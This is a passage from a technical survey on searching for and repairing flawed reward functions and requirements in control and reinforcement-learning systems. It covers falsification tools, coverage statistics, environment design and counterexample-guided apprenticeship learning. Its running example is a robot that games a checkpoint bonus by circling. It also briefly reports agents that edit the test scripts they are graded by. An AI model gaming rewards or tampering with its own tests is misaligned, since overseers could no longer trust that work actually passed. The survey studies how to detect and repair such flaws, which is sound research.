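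ForeSee, another tool in the competition, scores one part of the requirement numerically and checks only whether the others are true or false, which avoids comparing the two margins. It uses a tree search to decide which part to score.

The input format can also make a failure harder to find. In the 2026 competition, random sampling with piecewise-constant inputs found a violation of a requirement about first gear in all ten attempts, after 20.5 simulations on average. With the other input format, which lets participants choose the shape of the signals, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations.

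Slow simulations also limit the search. ARIsTEO, which is built on S-TaLiRo, targets models that take hours to run once. It fits a fast approximation to a few real simulations, looks for failures in the approximation and then checks them on the original model. If a failure isn't real, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. But a poor approximation can misdirect the search. For the table's requirement about low engine speed, ARIsTEO found a failure in four of ten attempts, whereas random sampling found one in all ten.

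### Requirement mining

Jin and colleagues built a loop around falsification that is the nearest forerunner of counterexample-guided reward repair. They were working with industrial control software, whose requirements are often vague or unwritten. Their method takes a fixed system and works out what requirement it satisfies. The engineer supplies a template with unknown numbers, for example "the speed always stays below $a$ and the engine speed always stays below $b$". The loop then has three steps:

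1. Find the tightest values of $a$ and $b$ that hold in every run simulated so far.
2. Ask a falsifier for a run that breaks the resulting requirement.
3. If it finds one, add the run to the collection and go back to step 1. If not, return the requirement.

Jin and colleagues describe this loop as an instance of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). For example, if the fastest run so far peaks at 110 mph, the loop proposes a limit just above 110. If it then finds a counterexample that peaks at 140 mph, it raises the limit to just above 140. On a model of an automatic transmission, the loop ended with limits of 155 mph and 4,858 rpm.

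The first step is quick if the template is monotonic, meaning that changing a parameter in one direction can only make the requirement easier to meet, as raising a speed limit does. A binary search can then find the tightest value without trying every value. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide monotonicity for every template, but an automatic solver did so for each of theirs.

Reward weights can be monotonic too. In the delivery example, lowering the checkpoint bonus can only help, so the counterexample with $k = 20$ passes rules out every bonus of about 0.526 or more, not just the 0.7 the designers chose.

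When a template has more than one parameter, several answers can be equally tight. One template stated that the car cannot reach 100 mph within a given time while keeping the engine below a given speed. The loop returned about 3,278 rpm and 49.9 seconds when it minimised engine speed first, and 4,997 rpm and 12.2 seconds when it minimised time first. A designer who repairs several reward weights has a similar choice, because different combinations can deal with the same counterexamples.

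The loop stops when the falsifier finds no counterexample, so a weak falsifier can end it too early. One template stated that the transmission, after changing into second gear, stays there for at least a certain time. With S-TaLiRo as the falsifier, the loop returned 1.79 seconds after 130 simulations. With Breach, it returned about 0.1 seconds after 1,015 simulations, which showed that the 1.79-second requirement was false even though the first run had finished normally. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Breach's more flexible description of the inputs, which let them vary the moment of first acceleration and rule out braking and accelerating together. They caution that the result does not show Breach to be the better falsifier in general.

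They also applied the loop to an experimental diesel engine controller whose Simulink model has more than 4,000 blocks. To find the highest pressure in the intake manifold, the loop tried eight candidates, and S-TaLiRo refuted the first seven but not the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

A second template for the same engine described how soon the pressure settles near its target. The falsifier found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating, so the loop raised the settling time repeatedly until it almost reached the end of the simulation. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, which no written requirement had covered, and Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table.

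Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replaced the alternation with a single search in S-TaLiRo. Their optimiser varies the system's inputs and the unknown parameters together, looking for the most extreme parameter values at which it can still make the system fail. Because of monotonicity, each result also applies to other parameter values. For example, a run that breaks the limits of 136 mph and 7,268 rpm also breaks every pair of limits that are no higher, so the method can rule out the whole region.

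Hoxha and colleagues' method returns parameters with a run that violates them, so the failure is certain. The loop by Jin and colleagues returns parameters for which the falsifier found no violation, though one may still exist. Applied to reward repair, the first method would give a designer weights known to fail, and the second would give weights that have passed every test so far.

Hoxha and colleagues implemented both methods in S-TaLiRo and ran them on a detailed engine model. Their own method took 1,000 simulations and about 5.6 hours, while the loop took 2,386 simulations and about 13.9 hours. They did not compare the quality of the answers because the two methods give different guarantees.

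A longer search can also change the result substantially. Ford published a problem about whether a transmission could change from second gear to first and back again. In about 300 simulations, S-TaLiRo found a case in which the transmission returned to second gear after 0.43 seconds. With 1,000 simulations, the shortest time fell to 0.1 seconds.

### Repairing a system model

*REAFFIRM* (Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) uses a loop similar to the one in requirement mining, but changes the system to meet the requirement instead of changing the requirement to suit the system. The engineer supplies a model, a safety requirement and a script that describes a possible repair, with one number left unspecified. The tool applies the script and uses Breach to find a value for the number. Whenever Breach finds a counterexample, the tool narrows the range of values and tries again.

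One of their examples is an adaptive cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. It estimates its own speed by averaging a GPS reading and a measurement from the wheels. The original design assumed that the GPS error was at most 0.05, but an attacker who sends false signals can raise it to 50.

One repair ignores the GPS whenever it differs from the wheel measurement by at least $\theta$. REAFFIRM searched for $\theta$ between 0 and 50 and chose about 7.09 in 88 seconds. Another repair keeps both sensors but changes the weight of the GPS in the average. The tool found no safe weight between 0.2 and 0.8. After Nguyen and colleagues widened the range to 0.1–0.9, it chose 0.154. A repair loop for rewards can also fail if the form of the reward or the allowed range of its weights excludes every good answer.

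Breach found no failures in the repaired models, but its search was limited to 30 seconds of optimisation per round and may have missed some. In the cruise-control tests, the false GPS error was a random constant, so an attacker who varied the error during the drive could produce behaviour that the tests did not cover.

### When each repair needs a new policy

REAFFIRM can test a new threshold immediately because the threshold directly determines the controller's behaviour, whereas a new reward weight affects behaviour only after an agent has trained on it. Repairing a reward therefore adds a third loop. The outer loop repairs the reward, the middle loop searches for a configuration in which it fails, and the inner loop trains a policy.

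For a fixed controller $\pi$, a falsifier looks for the configuration $k$ with the lowest robustness:

$$\min_k \; \rho\big(\varphi, \mathrm{run}(\pi, k)\big)$$

For a reward $r$, the policy changes with both the reward and the configuration:

$$\min_k \; \rho\big(\varphi, \mathrm{run}(\pi_{r,k}, k)\big), \qquad \pi_{r,k} \in \mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(r, k)$$

Taken literally, this requires a training run for every configuration the search tries. Training is also random, so the same reward can lead to different policies on different runs. With $R$ repairs, $N$ configurations per repair and $m$ repetitions of each configuration, the total is $R \times N \times m$ training runs.

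The search in the diesel-engine study used 7,000 simulations, each taking under 7 seconds. If each had needed a training run of 3 to 11 minutes, as deep networks did in the Hungry Thirsty study, the search would have taken between 15 and 53 days on one machine, without any repetitions. Most practical problems would take longer, because Hungry Thirsty is a very small task.

Robustness is also a worse guide for rewards than for controllers. With a bonus of 0.7, the delivery robot earns 10.7 on the direct route and $0.7k$ on the loop. The best policy delivers the parcel at every $k$ up to 15, so the robustness of "the robot eventually reaches the address" does not show that a layout with $k = 15$ is closer to failure than one with $k = 2$. At $k = 16$ the loop earns 11.2, and the best policy switches to circling.

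The gap between the best return that meets $\varphi$ and the best return that violates it shrinks before the failure appears, from 9.3 at $k = 2$ to 0.2 at $k = 15$, and is −0.5 at $k = 16$. A search can use this gradual change by minimising the gap, but it needs an estimate of both returns.

Several shortcuts reduce the number of training runs. The simplest is to train one policy for each repaired reward on a range of configurations, then search for that policy's failures by simulation alone. A search with eight candidates, like the one on the diesel engine, would then need eight training runs (24 to 88 minutes at the rates above) plus the simulations.

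Simulating a trained policy can miss a loophole that yields high reward only in rare configurations. If long loops appear in 1% of the training layouts, the robot may never learn to circle, although one trained mainly in such layouts would. Simulation can also raise false alarms, because a policy may fail in an unfamiliar layout even though the reward function favours the right behaviour there. The designers can check by scoring a known good run in the same layout. If the good run scores clearly higher than the failed one, the fault is probably in the training, and changing the reward function would not fix it.

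A warm start saves time by continuing from the policy trained on the previous reward, but that policy's behavior can hide a loophole. Suppose the robot has learned to deliver parcels and now faces a layout with $k = 20$ and a bonus of 0.7. Circling earns more than delivery only after 16 passes. A robot that tries five or ten passes loses reward and goes back to delivering, so the search reports no failure. The opposite error can occur at $k = 15$, where the repair has made delivery better than circling by only 0.2. A robot that starts out circling gains little by switching to delivery, so it may keep circling and make a successful repair look like a failed one.

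The designers could also train an attacker, a second policy that earns the proxy reward plus a bonus for violating $\varphi$. The bonus means it doesn't have to find the loophole by chance. If the attacker earns more than the ordinary policy on the proxy reward alone, the reward probably has a counterexample, but this isn't certain because the ordinary policy may be poorly trained. CRLFal's agent is also an attacker, but it controls the inputs to a fixed system rather than the robot's own actions. A language model can also serve as the attacker against a grader.

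A designer could also borrow ARIsTEO's approach and fit a model that takes little compute to predict which combinations of reward and configuration will fail. The designer would then need to run full training only on those combinations, but would miss any failing combination that the model wrongly predicted to be safe.

All of these methods depend on how well the inner loop optimises. At $k = 20$, an attacker that completes 14 passes before time runs out earns 9.8, less than the 10.7 for delivery, so the loophole appears harmless. A better-trained attacker that completes 16 passes earns 11.2, which is more than delivery. As in the traffic simulation, a larger network may find a loophole that a smaller one missed, so a designer who later trains a larger network on the repaired reward needs to search again.

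## How much of the configuration space a search covers

When a search finds no further counterexample, the designers need to know what that implies about the configurations it didn't try. Trying them all is rarely possible. A task with ten parameters, each at ten levels, has ten billion configurations. At three minutes per training run, the faster rate in the Hungry Thirsty study, testing one reward in all of them would take one machine about 57,000 years. Any claim about the untried configurations therefore needs a statistical argument or a proof.

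### Random sampling

Suppose the designers draw $N$ configurations independently, train an agent in each and see no failure. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all configurations fail, one draw misses them with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and all $N$ draws miss them with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If at least $\varepsilon = 1\%$ of configurations fail, the probability that $N$ independent draws contain no failure is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which first falls below 5% at $N = 299$. So 299 draws without a failure support the claim "under 1% of configurations fail" at 95% confidence.

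The required number of draws is roughly $3/\varepsilon$, so a bound of "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000 draws and "under one in a million" takes about 3 million. This number does not depend on how many parameters or configurations the space has. At 3 to 11 minutes per training run, the 299 draws needed for "under 1%" take between 15 and 55 hours. In a space of ten billion configurations, a 1% failure rate would still mean 100 million failing configurations.

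In the delivery example, suppose the number of possible passes, $k$, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 50, and the designers have lowered the checkpoint bonus to $w = 0.21$. The direct route earns 10.21. The loop earns 10.08 at $k = 48$ and 10.29 at $k = 49$, so it beats the direct route only when $k$ is 49 or 50, and the reward fails on 4% of layouts. Twenty random draws miss both values with probability $0.96^{20}$, or about 44%. If all 20 draws find no failure, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the reward fails on less than 14% of layouts. They would need 74 draws to have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

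They could also find it with a single test at $k = 50$, because a longer loop always makes circling more attractive. Knowing how a failure depends on a parameter can replace much of the sampling, but few parameters in a realistic simulator have such a simple effect.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the designers sampled. If most layouts in one city allow 49 or 50 passes, the robot will circle in most of them, even if such layouts were rare in the sample. The bound also covers only how often a reward fails, not how badly. A driving reward might cause a crash in one scene in a thousand, and 299 draws would include no such scene 74% of the time.

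The estimate also depends on each check giving the right answer. If training finds an existing loophole only half the time, finding none in 299 randomly drawn configurations supports the claim that under 2% of configurations have a loophole, instead of under 1%.

The designers must settle on the reward before they draw the sample. Otherwise they could add a special penalty for circling in each layout that failed, and the sample would show no failures even though the reward was unchanged everywhere else. Drawing a fresh sample for each repaired reward avoids this problem, but each repair gives a flawed reward another chance to pass. If ten successive rewards each fail in 1% of configurations, the chance that at least one of them shows no failures in its own 299 draws is about 40%. With 528 draws per reward, it is about 5%.

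### Repairs fitted to the sample

Scenario optimisation, a method that control engineers use for uncertain systems, gives a bound for a repair that uses the same sample as the test. The designers draw $N$ independent configurations and choose the best weights that satisfy a constraint from every one of them. Let $V$ be the share of all configurations whose constraint these weights violate. $V$ depends on the random sample, so the guarantee is, as *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) explains, a probability of a probability. For $n$ adjustable weights,

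$$P(V > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

With one weight, the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so the repair needs the same 299 draws as the test of a fixed reward. In the delivery example, the designers would choose the largest bonus for which no sampled loop beats delivery. This bonus can fail only in layouts with longer loops than any in the sample, and a sample of this size is unlikely to miss all the longest loops. Each extra weight lets the repair fit the sample more closely, which raises the number of draws needed to 473 for two weights and 1,049 for six.

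Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, point out that designers can use the method without knowing the distribution explicitly, as long as they can draw samples from it. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the main conditions. The allowed weights must form a convex set, each configuration's constraint must be convex in the weights, and the sampled problem must always have a unique solution.

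Reward repair only partly meets the convexity condition. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return of any fixed policy is linear in the weights, so requiring a particular reference behaviour to have a higher return than every unacceptable one is a convex constraint. Soundness requires only that some acceptable behaviour do so, and that constraint is generally not convex, because two sets of weights can satisfy it through different behaviours while their average satisfies it through neither. Fixing one reference behaviour for each configuration restores convexity but rules out some good weights. The bound does not cover rewards computed by a neural network.

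The draws must also be independent, so counterexamples from a falsifier do not count towards $N$. The designers can still use these counterexamples by imposing them as fixed restrictions on the weights before drawing the random sample.

### Coverage metrics

Robustness-guided search often finds rare failures with fewer simulations than random sampling. But when it finds no failures, the sampling bound does not apply, because the search does not choose its points independently. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes what such a result means as an important open question for nearly all of these tools.

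An example in *Causality-Aided Falsification* (Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo, 2017) shows how a search can miss a simple fault. A program reads a series of inputs between −1 and 1. It adds one to a counter whenever an input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and otherwise resets the counter to zero. The requirement is that the counter is at 5 or less after six inputs. Only six small inputs in a row violate it, which happens in one random try out of 15,625. Robustness does little to guide the optimiser towards small inputs, because if the last input resets the counter, the final count is zero whatever the earlier inputs were. Akazaki and colleagues add requirements about the counter at earlier moments, so that the search can make progress one input at a time.

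Coverage metrics measure how much of the configuration space a search has visited. The simplest divides the space into cells and measures the share visited. With ten parameters at ten levels each, 1,000 simulations reach at most one cell in ten million. A metric that is easier to satisfy counts the pairs of parameter values tried. In the same example there are 4,500 such pairs and each configuration contains 45 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 100 configurations. Those configurations can still miss a failure that requires three particular values. Some falsifiers instead try to visit as many of a system's discrete modes as possible, such as every gear of a transmission.

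None of these metrics gives the probability of failure in places the search did not visit. A visited cell may also contain a failure that the sampled point missed.

Both coverage and sampling depend on how engineers describe the space. Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, lets them write a distribution over configurations as a short program. For example, a program might place a car near the kerb at a slight angle and a pedestrian somewhere behind it. Other engineers can read the program and check whether the distribution resembles the conditions the system will operate in. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, samples scenes from the program, runs them in a simulator and searches for violations of a requirement.

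### Part-X

Part-X estimates how much of the space fails, including the parts it has not sampled. It divides the space into boxes and works as follows:

1. It simulates some points in each box and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness at every other point and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. If even the pessimistic predictions in a box are above zero, it labels the box as satisfying the requirement. If even the optimistic ones are below zero, it labels the box as violating it.
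3. It cuts each undecided box in two and samples the halves, concentrating on points where a violation looks likely.
4. It keeps spending some simulations on the labelled boxes, and withdraws a label if the new results contradict it.

The search ends when it runs out of simulations or the remaining boxes are too small to cut. Part-X then reports the violating regions and an estimate of the share of the space that fails.

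Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter whose automatic system must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground for 15 seconds. A configuration consists of the initial roll, pitch and yaw. They ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with uniform random sampling, whose estimates used 250,000 simulations. The table gives the estimates and limits in failing configurations per million.

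| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Uniform sampling runs that found a crash | Part-X estimate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

At 2,338.4 feet, uniform sampling found no crashes, although crashes exist. At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found one, but crashes may still exist because Part-X's interval runs from zero to 8.8 per million.

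By the sampling formula, 250,000 random draws without a crash support a crash rate under 12 per million. Part-X used the same number of simulations over its 50 runs, and its limit is only slightly better at 2,338.5 feet but over 200 times lower at 2,350 feet. Random sampling counts only crashes, whereas Part-X also uses how close each simulation came to the ground. The closest approach was less than an inch at 2,338.5 feet and almost 12 feet at 2,350 feet.

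The extra precision depends on the statistical model. The guarantee assumes that robustness is bounded and varies smoothly within regions, that the model's settings are known, and that its initial fit passes a cross-validation test. The system must also respond the same way each time it receives the same input.

Training a policy in each configuration breaks this last condition, because training is random. When applied to rewards, Part-X would also work better if it used the gap between the best acceptable and unacceptable returns instead of robustness. Pedrielli and colleagues leave random systems and larger numbers of parameters to future work.

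Part-X can also process another tool's results without running new simulations. Designers could use it to find the regions that an earlier search left undecided.

### Adversarial environment design

Designers can train an opponent to choose configurations instead of sampling them from a fixed distribution. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a teacher program picks configurations, called levels, and a student agent trains in them. The teacher usually picks levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the student's return. An impossible level gives a low return but no regret, so choosing it doesn't serve the teacher's objective.

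*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied whether this helps when the revealing levels are rare. In one task, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs there does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese.

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. A learner that stops within $\alpha$ of the optimum may therefore learn the wrong goal. A teacher that maximises regret would show this mouse only mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a learner within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum under every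 distribution of the available levels.

In experiments on three grid tasks, the share of revealing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With random sampling, agents needed a share of about 10% to succeed in two tasks and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method, ACCEL, makes new levels by editing old ones. When it was given the best possible return in each level, it was robust at every positive share tested in all three tasks.

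In practice, the teacher has to estimate the best return. When ACCEL used the highest return seen so far as its estimate, it did worse than random sampling in a task that involved collecting keys and opening chests. High scores in the revealing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimates were unreliable. Another option is to train a separate policy in each level, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a policy may fall short of the optimum in the hardest levels.

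*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines the same weakness in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, and the door blocks the way to the goal in only a few. Two common estimates of regret tend to miss these few mazes, because one favours mazes where the agent does better than predicted and the other needs at least one run with a high return.

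Their own estimate compares the highest return that the student predicted during a run with what followed. A level scores highly if the student predicts that it will reach the goal and then fails. They combined this estimate with a generator that builds the maze as the student explores it, making it easier to tell which parts of the maze caused the failure. The combination did best on 13 × 13 mazes, and its lead grew on 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes, although performance fell overall. Training took about four times as long as with methods that replay random levels.

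The estimate assigns zero to every maze the student has never solved, in order to exclude impossible mazes. This also excludes mazes that are possible but still too hard for the student, so the search may miss some of the most revealing ones.

A separate difficulty is that the usual guarantees hold only if the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, which they may not do. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that provably converges when the teacher's gain is exactly the student's loss. The algorithm outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

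All this work aims to train a better policy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the revealing levels. In reward repair, the reward may be wrong in exactly those levels. At $k = 50$ with a bonus of 0.21, a delivery robot that circles earns 10.5, the best possible return, so its regret under the proxy reward is zero. A robot that delivers the parcel earns 10.21 and has regret 0.29. A teacher using the proxy would therefore select this level for the second robot and train it to circle. To expose the loophole, the teacher needs a score for the intended objective.

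### Assisted reward design

He and Dragan get this information from the designer, using software to choose which environments to ask about. In their simplified driving task, a robot car must merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. An environment is one set of starting positions, and the reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, control effort and closeness to other cars.

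To infer the true weights $w^*$ from the rewards that the designer writes, the software assumes that the designer tends to choose weights that lead to good driving in the environments examined so far. If $\xi_{\tilde w, M}$ is the best trajectory in environment $M$ under the designer's weights $\tilde w$, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \mathcal{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, M})\Big)$$

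Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments examined, $R_{w^*}$ is the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. The software uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a belief, a probability for each possible set of true weights. Suppose the designer has looked only at roads where the cones are far from the car's path. On those roads, strong and weak penalties for approaching cones lead to the same driving, so both remain plausible.

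To choose the next environment, the software calculates how much the designer's answer would reduce the uncertainty about the true weights:

$$f(M) = H(w \mid \text{answers so far}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{answers so far and the answer for } M)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two equally plausible rewards, it is one bit. An environment where both rewards lead to the same driving provides no information about which is correct, while one where a cone blocks the left lane may provide almost the whole bit. The current reward often fails in such informative environments, because at least one of the plausible rewards leads to different driving there than the current one does.

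The development set has about 274,000 environments. For each proposal, the software draws 64 of them at random and compares 500 possible sets of weights in each, which makes 32,000 planning problems. This takes about four minutes because the car's dynamics are known and a planner can replace training. But the software can only choose from those 64. A type of environment that makes up 1% of the set appears among them 47% of the time, and a type that makes up 0.1% appears 6% of the time.

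He and Dragan first tested the method with simulated designers, whose true weights they knew. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing those where cars and cones are closest to the robot car. The weights inferred with their method performed better in new environments than those inferred with either alternative. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including an almost empty road with two other cars that led to a crash.

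They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards. After ten minutes of practice with the features, the experts did four rounds of revision with the different methods, producing 36 designs. There was no known true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules on speed, comfort, collisions and lane-keeping. The rewards designed with their method caused the fewest violations on average.

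The experts also rated how the car drove in the proposed environments. In several of the environments they rated as the clearest edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules. In three of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. A near miss scored the same as a safe drive because the collision rule applies only below a fixed distance. Tailgating broke no rule either. Hard braking, however, counts as a violation even when there is an accident ahead.

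For these reasons, He and Dragan argue against simply searching for environments with the most violations. A robustness score would have given the near misses a low margin, but it would not have detected tailgating unless someone had written a rule against it.

The method is not guaranteed to find edge cases, and it assumes that one set of weights works everywhere. It works best when the development set includes everything the car will meet after deployment. The driving experiment favoured the method here, because the other cars' positions varied over a narrower range in the deployment set than in the development set.

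### Proven coverage

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, cover a continuous range of starting states completely. They begin with a trained neural network that controls a machine, and build a simpler program that imitates it and is easier to verify. Their loop has four steps:

1. Pick a starting state that no verified region covers yet.
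2. Build a simple control program for the starting states around it, and try to prove the program safe there.
3. If the proof fails, halve the radius of the area and try again.
4. If it succeeds, add the verified region to the collection, and stop once the regions cover every starting state.

In this loop, a counterexample is a starting state without a proof of safety, which may or may not be a real failure. Each proof uses a function $E$ of the machine's state. $E$ is at most zero at the starting states and above zero at every unsafe state, and it never increases from one step to the next. $E$ therefore stays at or below zero, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

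In one example, an oscillator starts with a position between −2.5 and 2.5 and a velocity between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The first program's verified region left out some starting states, including position 2.249 with velocity 2. The loop built a second program for that state, and the two regions together covered the whole starting range. The final controller uses whichever program is verified for the current state.

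The method succeeded on all 15 benchmarks, which had between 2 and 18 state variables. For an inverted pendulum, it needed three regions and about 18 minutes. The original network made the pendulum unsafe in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs. Zhu and colleagues used the verified programs as a shield, which overrides the network whenever its next action would take the system out of the verified region. The shield prevented all 60 failures and intervened only 65 times.

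Such a proof requires equations for the machine's motion, limits on outside disturbances and a written definition of the unsafe states. The equations and $E$ must also be polynomials, so Zhu and colleagues replaced other expressions in the pendulum's equations with approximations. For the pendulum, a degree-2 $E$ produced no proof within two hours, while a degree-4 $E$ produced one in 23 seconds. For a line of eight cars, degree 8 exceeded the time limit. The loop may also keep halving its regions forever.

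The result covers the control program and the shield but not the reward. The network may still choose unsafe actions, which the shield must keep blocking. A proof about a reward would have to compare the best returns from acceptable and unacceptable behavior for every configuration in a region. This is easy in the delivery example. With a bonus of 0.2, the direct route earns 10.2 and the loop earns at most 10 for every $k$ up to 50. For a neural network in a complex simulator, neither return has such a simple formula.

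### Failures outside the parameters

Even a complete search covers only the configurations that the designers can describe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as glitches or missing rules that let an agent bypass the task, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Designers usually address these gaps by fixing the environment. A glitch that no parameter represents may appear in every sampled configuration, or in none if the simulator omits it.

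Software agents have an especially wide range of options. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that a natural-language task description does not list every permitted or forbidden action, and that real environments contain many tools and files that an agent might exploit. In the *EvilGenie* experiments, agents could edit the test script. A designer who varied only the programming problems and test cases could sample thousands of configurations without learning what happens when the script is read-only.

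The proof for the delivery robot has the same limit, because it assumes that the robot can pass the checkpoint at most 50 times. If the real sensor counts a pass whenever the robot rocks back and forth in front of it, the robot might collect 200 passes, worth 40 in total, without going anywhere. Lowering the bonus further would help only until the robot rocked faster, so the designers would do better to fix the sensor.

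## Repairing reward weights and logical task descriptions with a formal checker

A designer who has found a failure can correct either the reward or the policy. Much of the counterexample-guided work in reinforcement learning corrects the policy and leaves the reward unchanged.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, repair a policy that already earns a high reward, without changing the original reward. They use Bayesian optimisation to search for starting states and physical parameters, such as the mass of a cart, under which the policy breaks a safety rule. In each failing run, they find the first state where the policy's action breaks the rule. They train a second policy from the states just before that state, with a penalty for violations, and then adjust the original policy towards the second policy's actions.

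On a simulated two-legged walker, training the second policy took 2.8 million steps. Adjusting the original policy took another 20,000 steps, after which 200 more iterations of search found no failures. Changing the walker's reward worked less well. A walker trained from scratch with a penalty for violations failed in 45 cases, and one that also trained on the known failures still failed in 41 after 8 million steps. But on the cart-pole and pendulum tasks, retraining with the penalty and the known failures left no failures. The result for the repaired pendulum policy is unclear, because Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta report no remaining failures in their text but list 89 in a table.

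Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a loop that trains a safety critic alongside the policy. The critic is a network that predicts the lowest safety margin in the rest of a run, so the repair doesn't need to simulate every run. They warn that if the critic forgets earlier failures, the policy may return to its original parameters, and they suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They leave experiments to future work. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) also changes the policy. It interrupts exploration when a statistical test detects too many violations, and trains the agent offline to avoid them.

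Policy repair suits failures that come from training, such as when dangerous situations were too rare to affect the average return. If the reward itself favours the failure, retraining on it can bring the failure back. In the delivery example with a bonus of 1 and a loop of 15 passes, the designers could train the robot to take the direct route. But that route still earns 11 and the loop earns 15, so further training, perhaps after a change of sensors, would push the robot towards circling again. The lunar-lander task in Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's study may have a similar conflict. Some runs earned more than 200 even though the lander broke a safety rule by coming down too far from the landing flags.

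### Counterexample-Guided Apprenticeship Learning

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) introduces Counterexample-Guided Apprenticeship Learning (CEGAL), the closest match to CEGIS for rewards. The algorithm proposes reward weights, computes a policy for them, checks the policy with a formal tool and uses any counterexample to choose new weights.

Apprenticeship learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = \omega^T f(s)$, with a weight vector $\omega$ of length at most 1. The return of a policy then depends only on its expected features, the discounted totals that it collects on average:

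$$\mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\Big], \qquad \text{return} = \omega^T \mu_\pi$$

The algorithm estimates the expert's expected features, $\mu_E$, from the demonstrations. It then looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin:

$$\max_{\|\omega\| \le 1} \; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \omega^T(\mu_E - \mu_\pi)$$

It computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set $\Pi$, and repeats until some policy's features are close to the expert's. But experts usually demonstrate how to succeed, so the learned reward may not penalize a danger that no demonstration goes near.

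CEGAL therefore adds a safety requirement in a probabilistic temporal logic (PCTL), for example

$$P_{\le 0.2}\,[\,\text{true} \; \mathbf{U}^{\le 64} \; \text{unsafe}\,]$$

This formula requires the chance of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps to be at most 20%. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates that chance from a finite model of the environment and the policy.

A counterexample to such a requirement is a set of unsafe paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, because a single unsafe run does not violate it. Suppose a policy can reach danger by four paths, with probabilities of 12%, 7%, 5% and 2%. If the limit is 20%, the first two paths add up to only 19%, but the first three add up to 24% and form a smallest counterexample.

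A second tool, COMICS, finds these paths, and CEGAL calculates their expected features, $\mu_{\text{cex}}$. The new weights should separate the expert from the policies found so far, as before, and also separate safe policies from the failing paths:

$$\max_{\|\omega\| \le 1} \; \min_{\pi,\, \tilde\pi \in \Pi_S,\; \text{cex} \in CEX} \; \omega^T\big(k(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_{\text{cex}})\big)$$

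$\Pi_S$ contains only policies that have passed the check, and $CEX$ contains the counterexamples. The number $k$, between 0 and 1, balances imitating the expert against avoiding the counterexamples. At $k = 1$ the counterexamples have no influence, and the formula reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning.

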